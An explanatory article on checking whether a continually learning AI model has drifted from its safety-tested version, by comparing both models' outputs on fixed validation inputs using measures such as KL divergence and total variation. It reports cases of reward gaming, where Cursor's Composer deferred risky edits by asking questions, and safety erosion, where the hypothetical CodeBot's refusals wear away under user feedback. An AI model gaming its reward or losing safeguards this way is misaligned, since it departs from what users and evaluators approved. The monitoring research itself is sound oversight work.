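# Comparing a learning model with its tested version on a fixed validation set

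## Why compare a learning model with the version that was tested?

An AI model that keeps learning after its release may stop behaving like the model that passed its safety tests. To check for this, the developer can keep a copy of the tested model, run the copy and the current model on the same fixed inputs, and measure how far their outputs differ. If the difference exceeds a limit, the developer can test the model again, hold back the latest changes or return to the copy. This check has no settled name or single founding paper. It draws on research into continual learning (learning that continues after release), rules for accepting or rejecting updates, statistical testing and AI evaluation. Researchers in these areas variously call the fixed inputs "anchors", a "reference set" or a "regression set".

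### Parameters, updates and outputs

Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, consist of connected units. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit affects another. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, usually written θ. They start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little until the model responds usefully to inputs. Each round of adjustment is called an update. Learning, in this sense, is just a change in these numbers, and the model may then respond differently to the same input.

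The validated model runs on θ₀, the parameters that evaluators tested and approved. The updated model is the same model running on θₜ, the parameters after update number t.

For a given input, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws from those probabilities, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. Together, these probabilities make up the model's output distribution for that input. In an invented example, one model refuses a request for malware 98 times in 100, and another refuses it 80 times in 100. If each is asked once, both will probably refuse, but their distributions are far apart, and the difference matters a good deal with thousands of users.

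Training data is whatever the learning process uses to change θ. Deployment data is what users send to the system in service, and if the system learns from use, some of it becomes training data. The validation set is a fixed list of inputs that the developer keeps out of training and uses for the comparison. Validation sets in machine learning usually include known right answers, but this one doesn't need them because the developer compares the learning model's outputs with the validated model's.

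### How a safety test expires

Developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, as Fazl Barez describes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Because freezing stops the parameters from changing, users get the same model that evaluators tested.

The notation here is adapted from *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). Let z be everything inside the system that past experience can alter, and let x be an input. The system draws its output from the distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z is fixed, so the distribution depends only on x, and a test result from March still holds in June. The test may have had too few questions or the wrong ones, but its result doesn't become less valid over time. When a new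 release changes the parameters, evaluators test again.

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes and is released. From then on, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes more knowledgeable about exploiting them. Other users, mostly annoyed developers doing legitimate work, push back when it refuses. The model picks up a statistical association between giving way and satisfied users, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. After six months, without any attack or any decision to change its safety behaviour, CodeBot is no longer the model described in the evaluators' report.

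The example rests on the claim that the same weights hold both a model's skills and its training to refuse harmful requests, so learning that overwrites one could overwrite the other. Researchers call the sudden loss of old knowledge during new learning catastrophic forgetting, and they disagree about how serious it still is. Transformer reports that the problem is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy models of 35 years ago. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), considers it less of an issue now, because large models have more capacity and less interference, and because developers can train small add-on modules or mix in old data. Even if Chan is right, someone has to check whether the updated model has forgotten anything.

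CodeBot is hypothetical, but the company Cursor had a similar problem with Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model on users' reactions to its work. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but Cursor's engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The fault affected usefulness more than safety, but the mechanism is close to CodeBot's. Ordinary feedback created an unintended incentive, which led the model to behave differently from the version released.

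Chan argues that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually. In Chan's scenario, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That makes 720,000 updates a day, and repeating the whole evaluation after each one would require a new round of benchmarks and red-teaming (experts trying to provoke bad behaviour) every time. Developers therefore need a cheaper way to tell which updates to examine more closely. Barez lists "drift bounds" among several possible policies, none of which he considers fully developed. Under this policy, a deployed model must stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and a new evaluation starts automatically if it strays too far. Comparing outputs on a validation set is one way to measure that distance.

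### Context, memory and parameters

A system's behaviour can change after release even if its parameters don't. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the mechanisms of change into three levels. At CL1, the system adapts its responses to what a user said earlier in the session, and the effect ends with the session. At CL2, it writes to an external store, such as a file of notes about the user, and reads from it in later sessions. At CL3, the parameters change. One product can combine all three levels.

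Harmful behavior is easier to repair when it comes from a stored document than when training has built it into the weights. Someone can delete the document, but Barez points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from a series on language-model agents, also distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version that was extensively tested. The post considers updates that are both unbounded and unreadable much more dangerous. Changes to weights tend to be harder to read than changes to text, though the post allows that some could be interpretable.

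Of these levels, a comparison of θ₀ with θₜ checks CL3. If a chatbot has changed only because of its notes about a user, θₜ equals θ₀, and a comparison without the notes will find only random variation. To measure the notes' effect, an evaluator has to load them on only one side of the comparison.

How much CL3 is there in practice? The large general assistants mostly adapt through memory. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. In the spring of 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described memory features as already widely used and weight changes after deployment as still under research.

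That was already slightly out of date in one part of the market. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., September 2025) describes how Cursor trains its autocomplete model on the suggestions that users accept and reject. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. This closely resembles CodeBot, which Barez wrote about four months later. Composer followed in March 2026, with a new version as often as every five hours. A startup called Trajectory now sells the approach to other companies, retraining open models on feedback from each customer's users. *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* (UA.News) names the legal-AI company Harvey and the finance-AI company Rogo among its clients. According to MediaPost, Trajectory retrains its models weekly and aims to update them every hour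 or at every interaction.

By late 2026, learning from deployment is a commercial practice, but in specialised products and in batches hours or days apart. The time between batches allows for testing. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor runs each new Composer version through its evaluation suites and deploys it only if it finds no significant regressions. This is a faster version of the old cycle of freezing, testing and releasing a model. That cycle would not work for a model that updates at every interaction, unless the test were very fast.

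### The procedure in five steps

1. Save θ₀, the parameters that passed the safety tests, and keep them in a form that still runs.
2. Fix the validation set. Choose the inputs before looking at the updates, and keep them out of the training data.
3. Run the validated model and the updated model on every input, with the same instructions and the same settings for random sampling.
4. Compute a divergence for each input, meaning a number that expresses how far the two output distributions differ, and combine these numbers into a summary such as an average.
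5. Compare the summary with a limit chosen in advance. Below the limit the update stands. Above it, something happens: a fresh evaluation, a smaller update, a return to θ₀.

The procedure compares how the model behaves under two parameter settings when given the same inputs. People sometimes describe this as comparing old and new parameters, which can mislead because the procedure never subtracts one set of parameters from the other.

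Every answer to the earlier invented malware request can be classed as refusal or compliance. The validated model refuses with probability 0.98 and the updated model with probability 0.80. The gap between these probabilities, 0.18, is one simple measure of divergence. If the limit for requests of this type is 0.05, the update fails. The same calculation for a harmless question about sorting a list might give 0.01. The average over a validation set with one malware request and ninety-nine sorting questions would then be about 0.012, well under the limit, so the result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen and how their divergences are combined.

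A large divergence also does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse. According to Jain, Cursor's autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions after training on user feedback than the previous model, and its suggestions had a 28% higher accept rate. A comparison on fixed pieces of code would probably have shown a marked change, but that change was the purpose of the training. Divergence measures how far the model has moved from its tested behaviour, so somebody still has to judge whether the change is welcome.

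### What "algorithm-agnostic" means

Most techniques for keeping a learning model stable change how it is trained. Elastic weight consolidation, which Chan mentions as a possible way to protect a model's core beliefs, estimates how important each parameter was for earlier tasks and adds a penalty to the training objective for changing the important ones. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, often uses a penalty that grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of an older policy (a model seen as a rule for choosing actions). To use either penalty, a developer must be able to change the training objective and must decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to new learning.

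The comparison with θ₀ changes none of this. It needs only the two models and the inputs, so it runs the same way whatever method produced the update. However, unlike a penalty, which constrains the model while it learns, the comparison takes place after an update exists, so it protects users only if someone acts on the result.

The comparison works however a model was updated, which is useful because update methods differ. Cursor's autocomplete training needs fresh data from the version it is improving. Trajectory, as AI Engineer describes its research, has extended a different technique to learn from interactions that reach training after the model behind them has changed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with no training algorithm. Language models had access to their own weights through a programming session that blocked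 gradients and optimizers, the standard training tools. The models could read their weights, write in new values and test the result. A model with 27 billion parameters made itself 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. Because this method has no training objective, there is nothing to add the usual kind of penalty to.

A before-and-after comparison works there without any adjustment, and the experimenters used one. In their paired test, the edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the random draws), which removes much of the luck from the difference. They graded answers right or wrong, so they measured a change in accuracy rather than a divergence between output distributions, but the setup is the same. The comparison was needed because a smaller model in the same family, with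 9 billion parameters, submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on 200 unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. The experiment covered one model family at four sizes, so it provides little evidence about how often self-made edits go wrong.

Although the monitor is agnostic, it needs both sets of parameters, or at least the ability to query both models. An outside auditor could therefore run the check without seeing the user data, the reward or the training code, provided the developer keeps the validated model θ₀ available instead of overwriting it with each new version.

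The inputs and the conditions around them also have to stay the same. If the developer rewrites the model's standing instructions between two runs, the divergence reflects the combined effect of the new instructions and the new parameters.

Finally, the monitor needs a way to compare outputs. This is easy for a model that sorts images into ten classes, since each output distribution is a list of ten probabilities. A language model that writes whole paragraphs has too many possible outputs to list, and an auditor with query access may see only samples of the text, without their probabilities.

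## How is the difference between the two models calculated?

For a given input, p is the validated model's output distribution and q is the updated model's, so p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities the two models assign to an output y. The same formulas apply whether the output is a choice between refusing and complying or a whole paragraph of text, though paragraphs take more work.

### Accuracy and loss

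The most familiar way to compare two models is by their test scores. Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model answers correctly. Loss depends on the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If y* is the right answer, the validated model's loss on that input is −ln p(y*), the updated model's is −ln q(y*), and the change is ln[p(y*)/q(y*)], which the developer averages over the validation set. Both measures require someone to label every input with the right answer, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for a request for advice.

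*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) offers a drop in accuracy as one of three ways to check an update to a language model before adopting it. Another language model grades both versions' answers against known correct answers. The score is max(0, old accuracy − new accuracy), so an improvement counts as no change.

Accuracy and loss are averages, so improvements on some questions can cancel out declines on others. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much two equally accurate models can differ in which questions they get right. If both models have accuracy α and a is the share of questions that both get right, then each model alone gets a further α − a right, and both fail on the remaining 1 − 2α + a. None of these shares can be negative, so a can lie anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. Two models that each score 60% may therefore both be right on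 as few as 20% of the questions.

In one test, the language model Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before and after quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. However, the original and quantized versions were both correct on only 29.4% of the questions. This low overlap is less surprising given that each question had two possible answers, so 52% is close to guessing. Two independent guessers with that score would both be correct on about 27% of the questions.

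Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, had already found the pattern on tests where the models did much better than chance. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. They attribute this to models' tendency to have lower confidence in their wrong answers. When the top two options have nearly equal probabilities, a small disturbance can swap them. On one four-option test, a 4-bit version of Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. A wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right, and these gains offset many of the losses. *One Model, Two Precisions*, a 2026 comparison of quantized copies, reports similar behavior in a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion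 parameters. A low-precision copy scored 49.8% against the original's 49.6%, while 15.8% of its answers differed from those of an 8-bit copy.

Quantization only rounds the parameters, so these results might not carry over to learning. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared real releases instead. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 points. But the new model got 277 of the old model's 951 correct answers wrong, so it must have correctly answered about 259 questions that the old model got wrong. A developer who looked only at the drop in accuracy would have missed these changes, more than 500 in total. Both models had to answer without reasoning first and got under a third of the questions right, which leaves a lot of room for such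 changes.

### Counting changed answers

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two models' most probable outputs differ:

D = (number of inputs where the top output changes) / (number of inputs)

The calculation needs no labels, and it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues left these changes out of their count of "flips", and report that including them would have raised the count by another 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

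Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, propose a version for outcomes that matter to safety. Let g_t(x) be the kind of outcome that version t of a system chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a human or authorizing an action. The drift statistic is

D_{t,t+1} = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

and the developer estimates it as the share of requests in a fixed regression set whose outcome changes between consecutive versions. Putting g₀ in place of g_t turns it into a comparison with the validated model. The statistic suits systems that act as well as talk. If an assistant used to pass refund requests to a person and now approves them itself, the wording of its message hardly matters.

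Abbas and colleagues use a nonzero value only to flag requests for someone to inspect. They warn that the statistic misses changes in content when the kind of outcome stays the same. For example, if a system gave a safe answer last month and gives a dangerous one today, both count as "answered". They therefore want responses to be scored for correctness as well.

Counting how often the two models' top outputs differ also misses changes in probability that leave the top output the same. For the earlier malware request, the chance of refusal falls from 0.98 to 0.80. Refusal is still the most probable outcome, so the disagreement rate is zero, although users now get the malware ten times as often. Comparing one random answer from each model would detect some of this change but add noise, because two random answers from a model that refuses 80% of the time will differ on whether to refuse 32%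 of the time.

### Four measures on whole distributions

The remaining measures use all the probabilities and need no labels. In each formula the sum runs over every possible output y.

- Total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|
- Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]
- Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q

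Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1. The gap of 0.18 in the malware example is a total variation.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of log ratios. To estimate forward KL, we draw many outputs from the validated model, divide each output's probability under that model by its probability under the updated model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. For reverse KL, we draw the outputs from the updated model and invert the ratio. Both are zero only when the two distributions are identical, and neither has an upper limit. KL is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

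Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same value whichever model comes first. It is always finite because m, the average of the two models' distributions, gives some probability to everything either model can produce. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

### One changed prompt in a hundred

Suppose the validation set has 100 prompts. The update leaves the output distribution exactly as it was on 99 of them. On the last, a request that the model should turn down, the chance of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.10. For this prompt,

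forward KL = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.270 − 0.045 ≈ 2.22 nats

reverse KL = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.99) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.01) ≈ −0.229 + 4.050 ≈ 3.82 nats

| Measure | On the changed prompt | Mean over 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top output changed | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total variation | 0.89 | 0.0089 |
| Forward KL | 2.22 nats | 0.022 nats |
| Reverse KL | 3.82 nats | 0.038 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.50 nats | 0.005 nats |

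Every measure is large on the changed prompt and small on average. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, test a forward KL budget of 0.05 nats. This update would easily pass if that limit applied to the mean. The mean would also be about the same for an update that slightly lowered the chance of refusal on all 100 prompts, from 0.99 to about 0.953, even though this update nearly removes one safeguard.

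A high quantile does no better in this case. The 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the prompts do not exceed, is zero here. The 99th percentile is also zero, or about 0.02 if the software interpolates between neighbouring values. A limit on the 95th percentile allows five prompts in a hundred to change by any amount, which may be tolerable if those five are about cooking, but not if they are the only five about malware.

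The maximum is 2.22 nats, more than forty times the budget. Ariq and Shahid use the maximum for this reason, and it also identifies the prompt to inspect. However, a single corrupted or outdated prompt can block a good update. They mention a more tolerant rule that lets up to b of the m prompts exceed the budget, but they stress that it gives a different guarantee, and they did not test it. The maximum also tends to rise as the set grows, partly by chance when the divergences are estimated from samples.

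Averaging within groups is a reasonable compromise. If the changed prompt belongs to a group of ten malware requests, the mean for that group is 0.22 nats, over four times the budget, and faulty prompts in other groups don't affect it. However, someone has to choose the groups beforehand, and averaging can still hide a change that affects only a few prompts in each group.

### Why the direction of KL matters

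Forward and reverse KL differ most when one model does something that the other never does. Suppose an update takes a share δ of the probability away from the validated model's usual actions, in proportion, and gives it to a new action, such as deleting a user's files. Each old action y now has probability q(y) = (1 − δ)p(y). The new action has p = 0, so it contributes nothing to the forward sum, and

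forward KL = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/((1 − δ)p(y))] = −ln(1 − δ)

A budget of 0.05 nats therefore allows δ = 1 − e^(−0.05), about 4.9%. The budget limits how much probability leaves the old behaviour, but not where it goes. The forward KL would be the same whether that probability went to deleting files or to adding a friendly greeting.

An agent that takes 20 independent steps, each with this 4.9% chance, performs the new action at least once with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^20 = 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. Ariq and Shahid's analysis gives a general version of this. Forward KL adds up over the steps of a task, so 20 steps at 0.05 nats make 1 nat. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is then at most √(KL/2), which here is 0.71. The actual total variation of 0.63 is not far below this limit, so a per-step budget that looks strict guarantees little over 20 steps.

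Reverse KL has a term δ ln(δ/0) for the new action, which is infinite, so the update exceeds any finite budget. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but even if the validated model gave the action one chance in a million, reverse KL would be about 0.48 nats, nearly ten times the forward value. Total variation is δ, or 0.049, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.017 nats. Both correctly reflect the modest size of the change, but not the fact that the action is new.

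Forward KL is more sensitive than reverse KL to lost behaviour. If the validated model gave an emergency number in 5% of its replies to a certain prompt and the updated model never does, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is only about 0.05. This explains why Ariq and Shahid, who want to preserve what a model already does, choose the forward direction. A developer who is more worried about a model starting to do something dangerous should also compute reverse KL.

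Papers often write just "KL", whichever direction they compute. Dutta and colleagues average over the original model's outputs. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) averages over the updated model's outputs. Hoy and Celik do the same, but report the result in bits instead of nats. Sheng and Lu compute both directions, as well as Jensen-Shannon divergence, on multiple-choice questions. Because of these differences, a limit taken from one of these papers has no clear meaning in another's setting.

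### Comparing next tokens on a fixed text

A language model has too many possible answers to list, but it is possible to list every token it could produce next. A token is a word or part of a word, and Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

The usual method compares the two models at each position in a fixed text. The software gives both models the same prompt and the text up to that position, records their next-token distributions, then moves forward one token and repeats. Both models read the fixed text instead of generating their own, which researchers call teacher forcing. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, computes forward KL, total variation and the disagreement rate at each position, then averages each over the whole text.

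The fixed text can be an existing document, the validated model's own answer or the updated model's answer. Sheng and Lu use both models' answers in turn. Paula and colleagues look only at the first token after each prompt, so their check takes very little compute but doesn't cover the rest of the answer.

Felicio tested how well these numbers indicate changed decisions on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. With an average total variation of 0.03, for example, the most probable token changed at roughly 3% of positions.

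The number of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of KL, so halving KL removes only about 30% of the changes. This is because a small disturbance of size ε in the scores from which a model computes its probabilities changes both the gap between the two leading tokens and the total variation in proportion to ε, but changes KL in proportion to ε². The factor in front of the square root varied fourfold between models and texts, mostly because KL is averaged over tokens. In worked solutions to school mathematics problems, nearly every token is almost certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so the same mean KL went with fewer changed tokens than in ordinary prose.

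KL is mostly reliable for a monitor with one validation set. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose numbers of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. On the same model and text, KL put the pair in the wrong order 0.2% of the time. Across different models and texts, this rose to 10.8%, compared with 1.3% for total variation. A KL limit that works for one validation set may therefore be too strict or too loose for another. However, Felicio studied compression and artificial noise, and says that anyone applying the results to fine-tuning must check them first. An update learned from users may disturb a model less evenly than rounding does.

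One of Felicio's results does hold for any kind of update. The top token cannot change unless total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the validated model's two highest probabilities. If that model gives its first choice 0.98 and its second 0.02, total variation must reach 0.48 before the choice changes. For behaviour that the validated model was sure about, including well-trained refusals, the rate of changed tokens therefore rises only after the probabilities have shifted a lot.

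To save work, researchers often keep only the most probable tokens. Felicio keeps the validated model's top 64 and counts the rest as one outcome, which made KL too small by a median of 0.3%. Sheng and Lu keep the top 50 tokens of whichever model wrote the text and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. This also loses little on ordinary text, where those tokens held over 99.9% of the probability on average. But rescaling can leave a new action out of the calculation. If an update moves 4.9% of the probability to a token outside the old model's top 50, the rescaled old and new lists are the same and KL is zero. Counting the remaining tokens as one outcome keeps the 4.9% in the calculation.

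### Comparing whole answers

The developer can instead let each model write its own answers and compare those. If the token probabilities are visible, the developer can also estimate KL from these answers. Hoy and Celik have the updated model write an answer, take log₂[q/p] for each token it wrote, and average over the tokens. This estimates reverse KL in bits per token. An estimate of forward KL would use answers from the validated model. In the file-deletion example, none of those would contain the new action, so each would show only that a familiar action had become slightly less probable.

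An auditor who sees only text can sort the answers into classes, such as refusal, partial help and full help, and compare how often each class occurs. All the earlier formulas apply to these frequencies. Sorting can lower a divergence but never raise it, because differences within a class no longer count. This is an advantage if the ignored differences are harmless and whoever sorts the answers is consistent.

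Token-level and answer-level comparisons can disagree in both directions. A change of wording can produce a large token-level divergence without changing the outcome. If the validated model begins its refusals with "I" and the updated model begins them with "Sorry", the first-token distributions barely overlap, but both models refuse. A change of format can have the same effect. Paula and colleagues trained their models to answer with a bare letter or number, so part of the first-token divergence they measured may come from the models learning to skip the introduction.

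Conversely, a decisive change in behavior can barely affect the average KL if it occurs in a single token. Suppose the first word of an answer determines whether the model refuses or complies, and the probability of the refusing word falls from 0.99 to 0.10. If both models continue in the same way after any given first word, the forward KL for the complete answer is 2.22 nats, all from the first token. Averaging over an answer of 200 tokens gives 0.011 nats per token, and averaging again over 100 prompts, 99 of them unchanged, gives 0.0001. Yet anyone who read two or three sampled answers to the changed prompt would notice that the refusals had mostly gone.

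A fixed text also limits what the test can measure. If the text is the validated model's refusal, both models only continue a refusal, so the test misses what the updated model would write after agreeing to help. Scoring the updated model's own answers covers this case, and is worth the extra work for prompts that the validated model almost always refuses.

Sampling settings also affect the difference. Developers often lower the "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose a single token determines whether the model refuses or complies. At a temperature of 0.5, refusal probabilities of 0.98 and 0.80 become 0.9996 and 0.94, and total variation shrinks from 0.18 to 0.06. Probabilities read directly from the model therefore may not describe what users get. Answers sampled with the live system's settings avoid this problem, but they require more computation and contain sampling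 noise.

### Entropy and margin

Paula and colleagues track two measures of a model's certainty on a fixed reference set, entropy and margin. Entropy, H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it puts all of it on one. Margin, ln p(first) − ln p(second), is the difference between the log probabilities of the two most probable tokens. They compute each measure for the updated model and subtract the original model's value.

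Entropy and margin are not divergences. If an update turns a model that refuses with probability 0.99 into one that complies with probability 0.99, both stay exactly the same, while KL in either direction is 4.5 nats. Hoy and Celik's "bits increase" measures how much less probability per token the updated model gives to its own answers than the original gave to its own. It has the same weakness, because a model can be just as confident in a worse answer.

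These signals help interpret a divergence because they can distinguish kinds of change that KL alone does not. Paula and colleagues trained three small models, of about a billion parameters or fewer, on three tasks in turn with 500 examples each. By the end, Gemma's reverse KL from its original version was 8.0 nats, its entropy had risen by 1.5 and its margin had fallen by 7.8, so its first-token probabilities had become much less concentrated. Llama's reverse KL was also large, at 3.8 nats, but its entropy had fallen by 0.4 and its margin had hardly changed. Its first-token probabilities were about as concentrated as before, but often on a different token.

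### What the comparison costs

Scoring a fixed text takes less compute than generating answers, because a model can process all the positions in one pass. Writing an answer takes one step per token, and estimating how often a model refuses takes many answers to the same prompt. Once the two next-token distributions are available, calculating KL, total variation and the disagreement rate takes almost no extra compute. Felicio recommends counting changed decisions whenever both models can run on the task that matters.

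Checking several versions of an update multiplies the work. Ariq and Shahid test up to 20 scaled-down versions of each update on up to 1,280 stored inputs, which makes at most 25,600 comparisons. Their model is a single small layer, so the comparisons take about 86 million multiplications, which is a trivial amount of computation. With a large language model, each comparison would need a full pass through the network.

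The validated model's parameters never change, so the developer can run it once on a fixed text and store its outputs. The open-source program llama.cpp does this when it measures the effect of quantization. According to its documentation, as distributed by Debian, the stored file for one standard test text takes 11 GiB for LLaMA 2 and 37 GiB for LLaMA 3. Much of the difference arises because the file holds a number for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and LLaMA 3's vocabulary is about four times as large. Storing only the 64 highest probabilities and the sum of the rest at each position would cut the number of stored probabilities for LLaMA 3 by a factor of about 2,000.

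Stored outputs stop being valid if the developer changes the prompts or the standing instructions. They also don't help when the fixed text is the updated model's own answer, because the validated model has to score each new text. Ariq and Shahid warn that storing a model's internal representations of the inputs, instead of the inputs themselves, works only if the layers that produced them stay frozen. Most updates to a language model change those layers.

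In such cases the developer needs to be able to run the validated model, but this doesn't always require a second full copy. Paula and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the original parameters unchanged. They switch the adapter off to get the old distribution and on to get the new one.

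## Why not simply measure how far the parameters have moved?

Running two models on the same inputs takes computation, and someone has to choose the inputs. Subtracting the old parameters from the new ones is much quicker and needs no inputs at all. The usual measure is the straight-line distance

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ = √Σ(θₜ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over every parameter i. A developer could set a limit on this distance and test the model again whenever an update exceeded it. Unfortunately, the same distance can go with no change in behaviour or with a drastic one.

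### Two small examples

The model f(x) = a·max(0, bx) has two parameters, a and b. It multiplies the input by b, replaces a negative result with zero, and then multiplies by a. Many neural networks consist largely of units like this. When (a, b) = (2, 1), the output is 2x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Moving the parameters to (1, 2), a distance of √2 (about 1.41), leaves the function unchanged. Moving them from (2, 1) to (3, 2) covers the same distance but triples every positive output, from 2x to 6x.

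The parameters can move any distance without changing the function, since (0.002, 1000) also gives the same one. Ordinary training can cause such moves. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the parameters, pulls (2, 1) towards (1.41, 1.41), where the product of a and b is still 2 but the sum of their squares is smaller.

The other example is a linear model that gives each request the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is the log-odds that the model complies, so a score of zero means a 50% chance. The feature x₁ is 1 for every request and w₁ is −4, which makes the chance of compliance 1.8%. The feature x₂ is 1 only if the request mentions a certain product, and no request in the validation set does. An update raises w₂ from 0 to 10. The models before and after the update behave identically on the validation set, so every divergence is zero. But if a user mentions the product, the score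 becomes 6 and the updated model complies 99.8% of the time.

The parameter distance has an advantage here because it does register the change of 10. But it would also be 10 if nobody ever mentioned the product, so the developer can't tell from it whether the change matters.

Larger networks have the same gap. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes tests on networks with 809 to 82,205 parameters that classify handwritten digits. The results suggest that images of digits are not enough to determine these networks' parameters, and that determining them would require inputs unlike the digits.

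### The link between the two distances for small updates

For small updates, a formula connects the change in the parameters, Δθ = θₜ − θ₀, to the divergence. For one input, write p(y; θ) for the probability of output y under parameters θ. Forward KL is then

K(Δθ) = Σ p(y; θ₀) [ln p(y; θ₀) − ln p(y; θ₀ + Δθ)]

We can expand this in powers of Δθ. The constant term is zero, because the two distributions are identical when Δθ = 0. The linear term contains −Σ p ∇ln p, which equals −Σ ∇p. That is also zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so their changes cancel out. The quadratic term is the first that survives. Its matrix of second derivatives is −Σ p ∇²ln p, which equals

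F(x) = Σ p(y; θ₀) ∇ln p(y; θ₀) ∇ln p(y; θ₀)ᵀ

This matrix is the Fisher information. It expresses how strongly the output probabilities for input x respond to a small change in each combination of parameters. With F as the average of F(x) over the validation inputs, the average divergence is

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Reverse KL has the same leading term, so the direction of KL makes little difference for very small updates.

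Unlike the plain distance, the formula gives no weight to changes that don't affect the outputs. In the two-parameter model at (2, 1), a tiny step in the direction (−2, 1) leaves the product of a and b almost unchanged, and the formula correctly gives zero. In the linear model, every derivative with respect to w₂ contains the factor x₂, which is zero for every validation input, so the formula gives zero for any change to w₂. Like the validation set, it can't detect how such a change affects the outputs for inputs where x₂ isn't zero.

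It also fails for larger updates. Suppose a single parameter is the log-odds of refusing a request. If the model refuses with probability p, its Fisher information is p(1 − p), and the formula gives these results:

| Chance of refusal | Approximate KL | Actual forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 0.975 | 0.00051 nats | 0.00055 nats |
| 0.98 to 0.80 | 0.062 nats | 0.153 nats |
| 0.99 to 0.10 | 0.23 nats | 2.22 nats |

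The approximation is good for the smallest change but too low by a factor of almost ten for the largest. When a model is nearly certain to refuse, a small change in the parameter hardly affects the outcome, so the Fisher information is low. The formula uses this low value for the whole update, so it can badly underestimate the change when a model loses a well-trained refusal, which a developer would want to detect.

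The formula can also overestimate the divergence. If the two-parameter model's output is treated as a bell curve with standard deviation 1 centred on f(x), then at x = 1 the formula gives 0.5 nats for the harmless move from (2, 1) to (1, 2), although the true divergence is zero. This happens because the parameters that give the same function lie along a curve, while the formula gives zero only along the straight line tangent to that curve at the starting point.

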